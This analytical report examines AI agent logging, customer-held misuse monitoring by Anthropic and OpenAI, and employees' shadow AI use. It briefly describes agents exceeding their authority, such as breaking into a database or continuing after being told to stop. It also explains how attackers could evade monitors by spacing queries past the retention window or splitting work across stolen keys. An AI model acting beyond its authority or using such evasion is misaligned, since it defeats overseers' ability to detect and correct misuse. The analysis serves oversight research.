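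Developers can see much more of business use when they run the agent as well as the model. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service keeps each session's transcript until the customer deletes it, and OpenAI has a similar storage rule for its agents interface. If deployers move their agents to services like these, developers will be able to see whole tasks, though they still won't know outcomes such as whether Anna got her money.

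### What Anthropic has found in its customers' requests

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy is the most detailed published attempt to learn about agents from business traffic. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, using the surrounding instructions and conversation. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores.

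The results were fairly reassuring. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in the sample. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so the agent's mistaken good news to Anna would count.

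Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds, because in manual checks Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. The API data also doesn't distinguish real work from tests. Several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security exercises, including one for planting backdoors that steal access keys.

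The scores are Claude's judgement, and Anthropic recommends using them to compare actions, not as precise measurements. Some comparisons are odd. Agents that trade cryptocurrency on their own averaged 2.2 for risk, while agents that respond to fire emergencies and give fire safety information averaged 3.6.

Sampling by tool call also affects the widely reported finding that software engineering accounts for almost half of agent activity. Suppose Anthropic's customers ran ten coding tasks with 40 tool calls each and ten refunds with two each. Coding would make up half of the tasks but 95% of the calls. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample, which covers only its own models, overrepresents long workflows. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is therefore stronger than the evidence. Customer service agents could be fairly common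 and still make few tool calls.

Anthropic could study behaviour over time only in Claude Code, because it can link requests there but not in its API data. Claude typically worked for about 45 seconds without interruption. The longest stretches (at the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. New users let Claude act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The researchers think people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in.

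None of these figures measures how often customers' agents fail. The risk score reflects what might happen if an action went wrong, so a careful agent and a careless one could receive the same score for the same refund. Anthropic did estimate a success rate for its own employees, using Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded. On their hardest tasks in Claude Code, the success rate doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

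The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for, also draws on the API. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business uses through the API as automation, in which the user hands over a task with little further input, compared with about 50% on its chat service. For the January 2026 edition, it analysed API transcripts from November 2025. iAfrica, a news site, reports that the sample was one million API calls and that the ten most common tasks made up almost a third of them. The March edition used data from a single week, 5 to 12 February. Automation fell sharply in that API data, but PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributes the fall to a change in how Anthropic's system classified workflows, so the fall is not good evidence that businesses had started supervising their agents more closely.

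In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced weekly samples with continuous sampling and released API results by month. The report is mostly about chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and says little about business agents. Its main advance was to link survey answers from about 9,700 people to up to 20 of each person's sessions. Most respondents (86%) said AI made them faster. But the linked sessions came from Anthropic's own products, not the API, and the respondents were unusual. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women.

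Anthropic had to ask its customers what happened after the model answered. Economists held 66 interviews at 58 US enterprise customers and coded almost 300 uses of AI for its report *Working with AI*, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. They learned about the value of the work, which no API log contains, but the sample was small and deliberately varied, so it can't establish how common its findings are.

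Anthropic may also be starting to gather more evidence of failures. Inc. Russia reports that the company has introduced tools that show business customers what their teams produced, what it cost, and where workflows broke down. The tools combine Anthropic's internal analytics with surveys of the customer's employees. By default, Anthropic doesn't train models on this information. The reports go to the customer's managers, who may not want to share them.

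### What independent researchers can check

Outsiders get the results and methods but not the underlying requests. The Anthropic Economic Index website lets anyone explore how people use Claude across US states and hundreds of occupations. The autonomy study includes, in an appendix, the full prompts Claude used to classify tool calls. A university with its own agent could run those prompts on its own logs and compare Claude's ratings with those of human readers. That would be a useful test of the method, but it wouldn't show whether the 0.8% figure was right for Anthropic's customers.

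Anthropic also removes groups of actions that involve too few customers or too few calls. This protects companies with unusual products from exposure, but it also removes rare behaviour, which may include the failures that safety researchers most want to find. For example, a strange fault in one retailer's refund agent would not appear in the published groups even if it was in the sample.

Retention limits would make a later audit difficult even if Anthropic allowed one. Anthropic published the January edition of the Economic Index on 15 January 2026, using transcripts from November. Under its standard terms, it would have deleted the last of the API transcripts by 30 December. A researcher who asked for them on the day of publication would have been too late, unless Anthropic had kept anonymised copies.

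## Safety monitoring of logs that stay with the customer

Anthropic announced an alternative to its 30-day retention rule for its most capable models less than three months after the rule took effect. Under the alternative, prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer controls, and software searches them there for signs of serious misuse. This approach, customer-held monitoring, lets a developer learn something from logs it doesn't hold. OpenAI had previewed a similar system about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement.

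### The dispute over 30 days

The rule covered two models when it took effect on 9 June 2026 and six by 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic wanted to catch attackers who vary a forbidden prompt until it works. It also wanted to catch state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns, which its classifiers could detect only by looking across many requests.

OpenAI accepted this argument. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters an example, reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. Little in either conversation would trigger a filter that checks each one separately.

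The argument is plausible, but Anthropic gave few numbers to support it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company called for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that that period had to be 30 days.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes why many customers who understood the reason for the rule still couldn't accept it. A bank that lets another company store its data has to notify its own customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audit. In regulated industries, rules also restrict who may read privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, so these customers wanted their own staff to do any human review. They objected less to monitoring itself, since they already monitor their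 own employees for insider threats.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests, but predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not adopt such a rule, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR).

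On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models under ZDR for their own internal applications. For those customers, Anthropic relied on real-time checks and gave up the comparison across requests that it had just called essential. Anthropic thought either that these companies posed little risk or that losing their business would be worse.

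The public beta of EFS opened on 23 November. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a closed trial of Private Inference, a way to hide prompts from OpenAI even while the model processes them. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) that Private Safety Processing began rolling out in September. OpenAI does not seem to have published the technical white paper it promised for September.

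### From a stolen key to an alert

Suppose a thief copies the refund agent's API key and uses it for two weeks to ask Claude Fable 5.2 a few questions a day about weaknesses in a bank's software. Anthropic's real-time classifiers check each question and flag none of them.

EFS then stores the exchange in the customer's cloud account. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation for the beta, the encrypted records can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning. The customer holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and controls the audit log. Anthropic and the cloud host delete their temporary copies.

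Monitoring software searches a rolling window of this traffic for patterns. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, a Bloomberg report by Metz, cites Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, as saying that the software makes occasional 15-minute scans. Fifteen minutes seems to be how long a scan lasts, which leaves open how often scans happen and how far back they reach. Help Net Security had already criticized Anthropic in September for not disclosing the length of the window, arguing that an attacker could space out the work to escape detection. If the records last only 30 days, an attacker who asked one question every five weeks would never have two questions in storage at once.

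Who runs the software depends on where the customer buys Claude. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud host runs the safeguards and all the data stays in the host's environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. Anthropic presumably runs the safeguards on its own platform.

If the software connects the thief's questions, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Abdullahi lists some of the contents in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*: the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The case does not include the prompts and responses. The customer's security team retrieves the case from cloud storage or through an API, reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform, the team has seven calendar days to respond. Here,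 the team would find that no employee had asked about the bank, and would cancel the stolen key.

Anthropic's "Safety Case" records a suspicion that something went wrong, much like a helpdesk ticket, so even hundreds of them don't show that anything is safe. The name is confusing because in engineering and AI safety, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as a reactor or a railway signal is acceptably safe for a particular use.

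It is less clear how the security team reads the transcripts. Exame reports that EFS stores its records in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly, while Abdullahi describes the same staff reviewing flagged transcripts. Anthropic may provide a tool that opens the records, or the team may have to find the matching conversation in the company's own logs. In the second case, a company that followed OpenTelemetry's default and recorded no message content would have only an ID, with no transcript to review.

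The "customer" may not be the company that uses the agent. If the software company that built the refund agent holds the account with Anthropic, it controls the storage and gets the alerts. The retailer would hear about the stolen key only if the software company told it.

OpenAI's system appears to follow the same plan, but fewer of its details are public. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical detail was not public. The table compares the two systems as their makers and the press have described them.

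| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's cloud account, for 30 days | The customer's infrastructure; OpenAI is also developing storage on its own servers |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, including for content on OpenAI's servers |
| What scans the content | Automated software, in occasional 15-minute scans | Automated software; frequency not public |
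| What the customer receives | A Safety Case, without prompts or responses | The full alert |
| What the developer receives | An alert with metadata, then the customer's report | The category and severity of the alert |
| Who may read a flagged transcript | The customer's reviewers | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

In both systems, the customer's keys protect the text more from the developer's employees than from its software, which has to read the text to scan it.

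According to Abdullahi, EFS also doesn't cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs, the containers where Claude runs code, sessions of Claude Managed Agents, or workspaces set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Some of these have their own retention rules, so Anthropic may still hold the data. A company that moves its refund agent to Managed Agents can't assume that EFS will still cover it.

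### What Anthropic learns from an alert

Metz reported in November that when a problem is flagged, Anthropic gets an alert as well as the customer, but does not get access to the related data. Anthropic's September announcement could give the impression that only the customer finds out, because Anthropic wrote that flags "go directly to the customer" and that its own employees would not need to review them.

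These accounts are compatible, because the September promise was about who reads the content. Abdullahi likewise says Anthropic receives metadata from the monitoring but no prompts or responses. The announcement may have left out the second alert, or Anthropic may have added it later. In the beta, both Anthropic and the customer receive information, but the customer receives more.

In late November, Anthropic's general API documentation still included the two-year exception for flagged content, which fits poorly with a system in which Anthropic never keeps the flagged text. The exception may apply only when a real-time classifier flags the text, before it reaches the customer's storage.

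EFS gives Anthropic less evidence than the June rule did. Under that rule, a few approved reviewers could open a flagged conversation. If an agent had broken into a database it was supposed to leave alone, they could have traced each step. With EFS, they learn only that a case exists in some category and whatever the customer chooses to write back. Anthropic has also promised not to train classifiers on the data, so it can't use missed or misjudged conversations to retrain the monitor.

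### False alarms, silent customers and split attacks

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. A company might have a million sessions a month, ten of which are part of an attack. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent session in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. If it wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, it would produce about ten false alarms, and nearly half of its alerts would be real. The usefulness of EFS to a security team therefore depends heavily on its false-positive rate, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

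The errors are worse when only context separates misuse from legitimate work. A security firm that tests banks' software, for example, would ask many of the same questions as a thief. Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags still adds value by clearing false positives, but under EFS the reviewer works for the customer. As Help Net Security puts it, the alert queue is "now yours to staff". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* found few details on how OpenAI would handle false positives. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to take action against an account. A customer that wants to appeal can share the relevant conversations, but a law firm that isn't allowed to share them would have to appeal without its best evidence.

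A customer might also ignore its alerts. Anthropic would probably notice, since it has its own alert and a deadline for the reply, but it's unclear what it would do if the seven days passed without one. It would have to decide whether to restrict a paying customer based only on a category and a list of IDs.

The design is weakest when the customer is the misuser. The alert then goes to the people it is about, so they learn that somebody has noticed. They can report it as a false positive, and Anthropic cannot read the transcripts to check. Repeated alerts in the same category might still make Anthropic suspicious. OpenAI has a stronger fallback, because its terms let it withdraw ZDR from a customer to investigate severe risks. Both companies also restrict these arrangements to eligible customers, which should keep out some bad actors. A stolen key is a much easier case, because the customer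 is the victim and wants to catch the thief. The same is true when an employee misuses the company's account without the security team's knowledge.

If an attack is spread over several customers, each customer's storage holds only part of the record. An attacker with keys stolen from five customers, for example, could divide the work evenly among their accounts, and each customer would then hold logs of a fifth of the attack. Help Net Security cites a September report in which Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, where an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Those organisations were targets and not necessarily Anthropic's customers.

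Anthropic could notice five similar cases in the same week if all five parts raised alerts, but it would have no alerts to compare if none did. Monitoring that stored everyone's requests together could in principle find the connection, which was one of the better arguments for the June rule. Splitting the traffic among Amazon, Google and Anthropic makes the comparison even harder, since the hosts run some of the monitoring.

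Anthropic's model launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, calls EFS state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published the share of attacks its system catches. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS in private testing, but customer satisfaction is weak evidence about undetected attacks. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* sensibly concluded in September that the system's detection and false alarms would need evaluation once it ran at larger scale.

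An outside team could run a fairly simple test of EFS without exposing anyone's data. The team would plant simulated attacks in a volunteer company's traffic, spread them over different periods and accounts, and count how many produce a Safety Case. The test could also include innocent work that resembles an attack, such as the security firm's questions about banks. The results would be a start, though they would not settle how EFS performs against attackers more inventive than the testers.

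### Private Inference

ZDR is a promise about what happens after the model has answered. While the model is working, the prompt is on an operator's machine, and the customer relies on the operator not to look at it. OpenAI is trying to reduce that reliance with Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to run the computation in an isolated hardware environment with verifiable access controls. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* compares it to Apple's method for handling Siri requests in the cloud. As of late November, OpenAI had not announced a date for a wider launch.

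Customers would still have to trust other parties. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that systems of this kind do not give the same guarantees as end-to-end encryption, because users depend on the hardware manufacturer, network operators and the abuse monitoring, among others. Depending on the monitoring is especially awkward because it is designed to read private text and send out a signal, so customers need assurance that it sends nothing else.

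Sai Deep Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds infrastructure for monitoring logs that stay with the customer. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues for this approach but names appeals, incidents and software updates among its challenges. With updates, for example, a customer may have checked that one version of the monitor reveals only a category and a severity. When OpenAI changes the monitor to catch a new kind of attack, the customer has to check it again or trust OpenAI that this is still true.

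The main drawback for a safety record is that someone has to decide in advance what the software will report. A developer that learns of a new kind of failure can in principle search up to 30 days of its ordinary API traffic for similar cases. With Private Inference and customer-held storage, it would have to write a new check and be able to run it on the customers' data. Failures that nobody has thought of yet are the most important for a safety record to reveal and the hardest to write a check for.

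### Would anyone hear about Anna's refund?

Both systems report unintended behaviour by agents as well as deliberate misuse by people. EFS looks for stolen credentials, attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and agents that act beyond their users' intentions. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that exploits software vulnerabilities to get into an internal database without authorisation. OpenAI is concerned about agents that continue to act after being told to stop.

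The refund agent arguably also exceeded its authority when it paid Alan Reid without checking whose order it was. But neither company lists mistakes of this size as a target, and a monitor that flagged every one would raise so many alerts about wrong refunds that the thief's questions would be hard to find. Anna's case would almost certainly raise no alert, and neither would most of the failures that deployers deal with every week, such as a misquoted returns policy or an answer based on a search that timed out.

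Neither Anthropic's EFS nor OpenAI's preview gives outside researchers access. Abdullahi reports that Anthropic uses the stored data only for automated safety monitoring. Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100, and its announcement lists banks, payment companies and consultants but no independent researchers. Anthropic designed EFS for these customers, who wanted fewer people to see their data. A deployer can still show its own logs to a university, as before, within the limits of its contracts and the law.

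Anthropic could still make some information from the alerts public by publishing how many Safety Cases it opens per million requests, in which categories, and how many of them customers confirm as real. Those figures would not reveal anyone's prompts, and they would be more informative about agents exceeding their authority than any collection of news stories.

However, they would not explain the failures. If 40 customers each reported an agent that got into a database without permission, Anthropic could not tell from the category whether the cause was one fault in the model, one badly written tool that all 40 had installed, or 40 unrelated mistakes. The transcripts would show which it was, but they would be in 40 separate cloud accounts.

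If the refund agent runs on a Fable model under EFS, one of those accounts may also contain an unusually full record of what happened to Anna. For 30 days, the account could hold her complaint, the search result with both orders, and the model's reasoning, which the retailer's own trace lacks. But the customer's staff cannot read the record directly, Anthropic's staff may not read it at all, and nothing in it should cause the monitoring software to flag it.

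## Employees' use of AI tools their employer has not approved

Traces, retention settings and customer-held monitoring cover only the AI systems a company has set up. They miss shadow AI, which is employees' use of tools the company never approved. When such a tool makes a mistake, the company usually records it as the employee's.

Suppose Tom works in the retailer's customer service team and answers the messages that the refund agent can't handle. A customer asks whether she can return a toaster after 40 days. Tom pastes her message into his personal ChatGPT account, which drafts a reply giving her 60 days, although the retailer's policy allows only 30. Tom sends the reply without checking it, so the retailer's mail server holds an email from Tom that misstates the policy, with no sign that a model wrote it.

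### What counts as shadow AI

Employees who use unapproved AI tools typically do so through a personal account, as Tom did. OpenAI may hold his conversation, under consumer terms that differ from its business terms, but it has no reliable way to tell that he was at work. The retailer has at most a network log entry of his visit to the site.

Tom could also use the free version of a tool that the retailer pays for, perhaps because nobody gave him a licence. This is easy to miss, since the tool's name is on the approved list. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, which Akamai bought and whose software monitors employees' AI use. About 47% of the AI conversations in the data took place under personal identities. Of those under a corporate email address, 14.4% ran on a personal licence. These figures imply that about 45% of the conversations took place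 on a business licence.

Sometimes the AI comes with software that the employer did approve. The retailer might have bought its helpdesk program years ago, and last month the supplier added a button that suggests replies. In *Risks of 'Shadow AI'*, Rowe cites a warning from the security company Zscaler that such features are often on by default and get past older security filters. It's debatable whether this counts as shadow AI, since Tom only pressed a button in a program he was supposed to use.

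The most capable unapproved tool is an agent that Tom installs on his work laptop and connects to his email and the order system. He could also download an open-weight model and run it on the laptop.

| Tool | What the retailer could hold | What others could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Personal chatbot account | Tom's email to the customer; perhaps a log of his visit to the site | Developer: the conversation, with nothing to mark it as work |
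| Free version of an approved tool | The same, with nothing in the tool's business account | Developer: the conversation, perhaps under Tom's work address |
| AI feature in approved software | The email; the suggestion, if the software saves it | Software supplier: the suggestion. Developer: one request among many from that supplier |
| Agent on the laptop, with an online model | Actions under Tom's name; files on the laptop, until somebody deletes them | Developer: the model calls, under whichever account pays for them |
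| Model running on the laptop | Chat history, if the program saves it | Nothing |

If the program in the last row saves no history, there is no record anywhere. In the other rows a record may exist, but the retailer can't ask for it without knowing about the tool. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) makes this point about lawsuits, where a company must preserve relevant records but can't apply a preservation order to a system it doesn't know exists.

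### Why survey estimates range from a fifth to most workers

One of the lowest estimates of unapproved AI use comes from the computer maker Lenovo. It found that between one-fifth and one-third of workers use AI outside the IT department's governance, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. At the high end, a TechRadar column cites a late-2025 report by the security company UpGuard, in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI.

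TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security* compares senior decision-makers with other employees. The security company BlackFog commissioned a survey from Sapio Research, and LexisNexis surveyed professionals. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) covers breaches of company policy. SalesTechStar and Udinmwen (2026), in *'Intentionally hide using AI'*, both report on a survey of office workers, apparently by the software company PagerDuty.

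| Survey | What it measured | Sample | Result | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | AI use outside IT governance | 6,000 full-time employees of organisations with at least 1,000 staff, in 12 countries; December 2025 and January 2026 | One-fifth to one-third | Computers and IT services |
| TrustedTech | Use of unapproved AI tools | 2,001 UK and US employees; March 2026 | 65% of decision-makers; 31% of others | Microsoft cloud services |
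| KPMG | AI use that contravenes policies and guidelines | Employees; published August 2025 | 44% | Consulting |
| BlackFog | Use at work of AI tools the employer hasn't sanctioned | 2,000 employees of UK and US companies with more than 500 staff; November 2025 | 49% | Software against data theft |
| LexisNexis | Generative AI use without formal approval | Professionals | 53% | Legal and business information |
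| PagerDuty, via SalesTechStar | Use of AI that respondents believed company policy didn't permit | Office professionals; published June 2026 | Two-thirds | Software for handling IT incidents |

All of these sponsors sell products or advice that a company worried about shadow AI might buy. KPMG's research is the closest to academic work, because KPMG runs an international study of AI with the University of Melbourne. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* compares that study with one from late 2022 and reports that AI use at work rose sharply in all 17 countries that both covered. No independent survey from 2026 seems to have measured unapproved use.

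Much of the spread comes from differences in what the surveys count. An employee whose company has no rules on AI is outside IT governance but isn't breaking any policy. Someone who uses the free version of an approved tool might or might not report using an unapproved one. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports that about 14% of employees in TrustedTech's survey used AI tools at work without knowing whether their employer had approved them. In KPMG's results, 44% of employees had broken policies or guidelines in their use of AI, but only 41% said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. Perhaps some employees broke older rules, such as those on confidential data.

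The choice of respondents matters just as much. TrustedTech's two rates would give an overall figure of 38% if decision-makers made up a fifth of the sample and 48% if they made up half, even if nobody's behaviour changed. The rate also varies by industry. *It & telecoms workers most likely to use shadow AI* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives TrustedTech's figures as 73% in IT and telecoms and 59% in finance. Some surveys leave out people who don't use AI much. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* relies on office workers already familiar with AI tools, who will naturally have more unapproved use than the whole workforce.

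Headlines can exaggerate the results further. Lenovo announced its survey under the title *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* (2026). HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that more than 70% of employees in the survey use AI every week. At most a third did so without IT oversight.

The surveys show fairly clearly that unapproved use is common in large companies. They show much less about how much work it involves, because an employee who once asked a personal chatbot to shorten an email can count the same as one who uses it all day.

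### What network tools detect and miss

Security companies can measure use directly. Netskope, which sells software that inspects traffic between employees' devices and the internet, published anonymised results for October 2024 to October 2025. Among people who used generative AI apps, the share using personal ones fell from 78% to 47%, while the share using accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. The share switching between the two, who count in both groups, rose from 4% to 9%. A 2026 report on Europe, apparently also Netskope's, shows the same pattern. Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* reports that personal use fell from 79% to 43% and switching rose from 7% to 15%.

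The match between Netskope's 47% and Akamai's 47% is a coincidence, because Netskope counts people and Akamai counts conversations. One heavy user can add hundreds of conversations to Akamai's total. The average person in Akamai's data had 36 conversations, and the top 5% each had at least 144.

Netskope found that only 15% of users in the average organisation interacted with AI apps in a given month. If 47% of those used personal apps, that is about 7% of all users, far below the half that BlackFog found. Part of the gap arises because Netskope measured use in a particular month, while BlackFog measured use at any time. Netskope's customers have also bought software to control unapproved AI use, and some of their employees presumably use their phones instead.

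The simplest way for employees to avoid tools that inspect company network traffic is to use AI on a phone connected to a mobile network. A model running on a laptop produces no traffic to inspect, and an AI feature inside approved software may look like ordinary use of that software. AI tools that few employees use are also easy to overlook. Akamai found that, on average, more than 20% of an organisation's staff used each of the top four AI apps, but the share fell below 5% after the tenth app and nearly to zero by the thirtieth.

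Tools that detect unapproved AI use normally look for confidential data leaving the company. Netskope counted an average of 223 data policy violations per organisation per month, most often involving source code. This count includes only detected violations, and half of the organisations had no enforceable data policy for AI apps, so a company with no recorded violations may have no way of detecting them.

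In Tom's case, such a tool might detect that he pasted a customer's name and address into a personal account. Nothing would prompt it to flag the reply, which contained the mistake. Akamai recommends inspecting responses as well as prompts. This could give an employer the whole conversation, although privacy law limits how closely employers may watch their staff. Somebody would still have to compare the reply with the returns policy.

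### IBM's breach figures

The most quoted evidence of harm from shadow AI is IBM's annual study of data breaches. For the latest edition (IBM, 2026), the Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery reports that the share of incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year, and that breaches involving it cost an average of $5.39 million. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. About half of the shadow AI incidents led to lost or compromised data, and in about one in five the organisation paid a regulatory fine.

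The link between shadow AI and the extra $400,000 is a correlation. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) went further and claimed that shadow AI and a lack of governance "are driving up breach costs". That is plausible, since a company will struggle to contain a leak through a tool it doesn't know about. But companies with a lot of shadow AI may also differ from others in size, industry and general carelessness about security.

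Location alone could explain the $400,000 gap. The average US breach cost $11.5 million, more than twice the global average, so a gap of that size would appear if the share of US companies were five or six percentage points higher among the shadow AI cases than in the whole sample.

IBM's study also can't show whether shadow AI makes a company more likely to be breached, because it covers only organisations that had a breach. A comparison would need companies without breaches, and if the surveys are roughly right, most of those also have employees using unapproved tools. The jump from 20% to 43% is hard to interpret because companies may have become better at noticing shadow AI since IBM first asked about it in 2025. Each edition also covers a different set of organisations, which Ponemon doesn't choose at random.

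Shadow AI can still cause harm, but a study of data breaches covers only security failures, so it would not include Tom's wrong answer about the toaster.

### Agents that employees install themselves

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people can install on their own computers. Agents of this kind can read email, open files and run code with the user's own permissions. According to the TechRadar column, by a director at the cyber-risk company Resilience, OpenClaw collected 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks. A star is roughly a bookmark, so the count shows a lot of interest in early 2026 but not how many copies run on work laptops. The closest survey figure is from BlackFog, which, as Rowe reports, found that 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. That could include connections as minor as linking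 a chatbot to a calendar.

The security problems are better documented than the spread. Cisco's researchers tested the top-ranked add-on in OpenClaw's public collection and found that it was in effect malware that quietly sent data to an attacker's server. It had been downloaded thousands of times and was one of at least 230 malicious add-ons that appeared within weeks. The security company Kaspersky found 512 vulnerabilities in a single audit, eight of them critical. The column gives these figures second-hand, but they come from companies that examined the software, so they are more useful than another opinion poll.

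Suppose Tom installs OpenClaw and lets it answer customers and issue small refunds through his login to the order system. It makes the same mistake as the official refund agent and pays the wrong customer, and the order system records the refund as Tom's. The retailer could have a trace of Anna's refund, with the search result and the model's choice, but the equivalent evidence for Tom's refund would be in whatever files the agent saved on his laptop. Those files may disappear when he leaves and the IT department wipes the machine. Tom may not be able to explain the mistake either, because he wasn't watching.

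Security software has trouble detecting such agents because, as the column points out, an email from an agent looks identical to one from its user. Network traffic can reveal some of them. Netskope explains that programs calling OpenAI's models connect to a different address from people using ChatGPT in a browser, and that 70% of organisations have traffic to the address used by programs. If the retailer knew which of its systems should be making those calls, it could notice that Tom's laptop was making them too. This wouldn't work for an agent using a model on the laptop itself.

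AI browser extensions are a less dramatic version of the same problem. Akamai found that about 18% of users at medium-sized companies and 10% at large ones had an AI extension in their browser. About 73% of the extensions requested high or critical permissions, which can include access to the pages an employee has open.

### Why employees hide their AI use

Many employees see little wrong with using unapproved AI tools. In BlackFog's survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option, and 21% expected their employer to ignore unapproved use as long as the work was on time. BetaNews' *Shadow AI?* describes others who hide their use because they fear they will look lazy or less competent, or seem to be cheating, and reports that 30% fear they could lose their job over it.

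Monitoring can lead employees to avoid approved tools. Decision-makers in TrustedTech's survey were more likely than other employees to believe that their organisation monitored AI use, and Help Net Security suggests that some may prefer unapproved tools because they don't want their names attached to the activity. If so, a company that logs its approved chatbot more thoroughly could record fewer conversations.

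It's unclear how often employers punish people for using unapproved AI tools. In the survey that SalesTechStar covered, 48% of those who had used AI tools that may not have been allowed said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning. Since two-thirds had used forbidden tools, this would mean employers had disciplined almost a third of office workers over AI, which is hard to believe. Respondents may have understood "consequences" loosely.

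### What employers can do about it

Nearly a third of the employees in TrustedTech's survey said they would keep using AI even if their employer prohibited it and could discipline them. The TechRadar column cites a figure of 46% from the company Software AG. These answers are about a hypothetical ban, and they also suggest that a ban would stop many people. But those who continued would have more reason to hide it, so the employer would learn even less about what goes wrong.

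A milder approach is to block particular apps, as 90% of the organisations in Netskope's data do. Netskope considers this very effective because the number of AI apps it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number the average organisation uses grew from six to eight. But most of the new apps might never have attracted its customers' employees anyway, and blocking would also look effective in these figures if employees switched to using AI on their phones.

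Giving employees good, approved AI tools is the most promising response to unauthorised use, though the evidence is weaker than its supporters imply. The TechRadar column mentions a single, unnamed healthcare system where unauthorised use fell by 89% after it replaced a ban with approved tools, but doesn't explain how the fall was measured.

Netskope's data is broader and more mixed. Over a year, the share of AI users who used personal apps fell from 78% to about 47% as managed accounts spread. But the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled, so the number using personal apps still rose by roughly 80%. Switching between accounts also grew, which suggests that some employees have an approved tool but still find a personal one more convenient.

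One clear advantage of an approved tool is that the employer can keep its conversations as a safety record. If Tom had asked the retailer's own chatbot about the toaster, the retailer could have found the wrong answer in that record.

**Discovery software and audits.** ComplexDiscovery recommends looking for unapproved tools in network traffic, browser data, login records and expense claims. Only 29% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study regularly audited for unsanctioned AI, down from 34% in the previous edition. Expense claims will miss many of these tools, because 55% of the professionals LexisNexis surveyed paid for their own. An audit can show the retailer only that Tom uses ChatGPT, and the retailer would probably have to ask him what ChatGPT got wrong.

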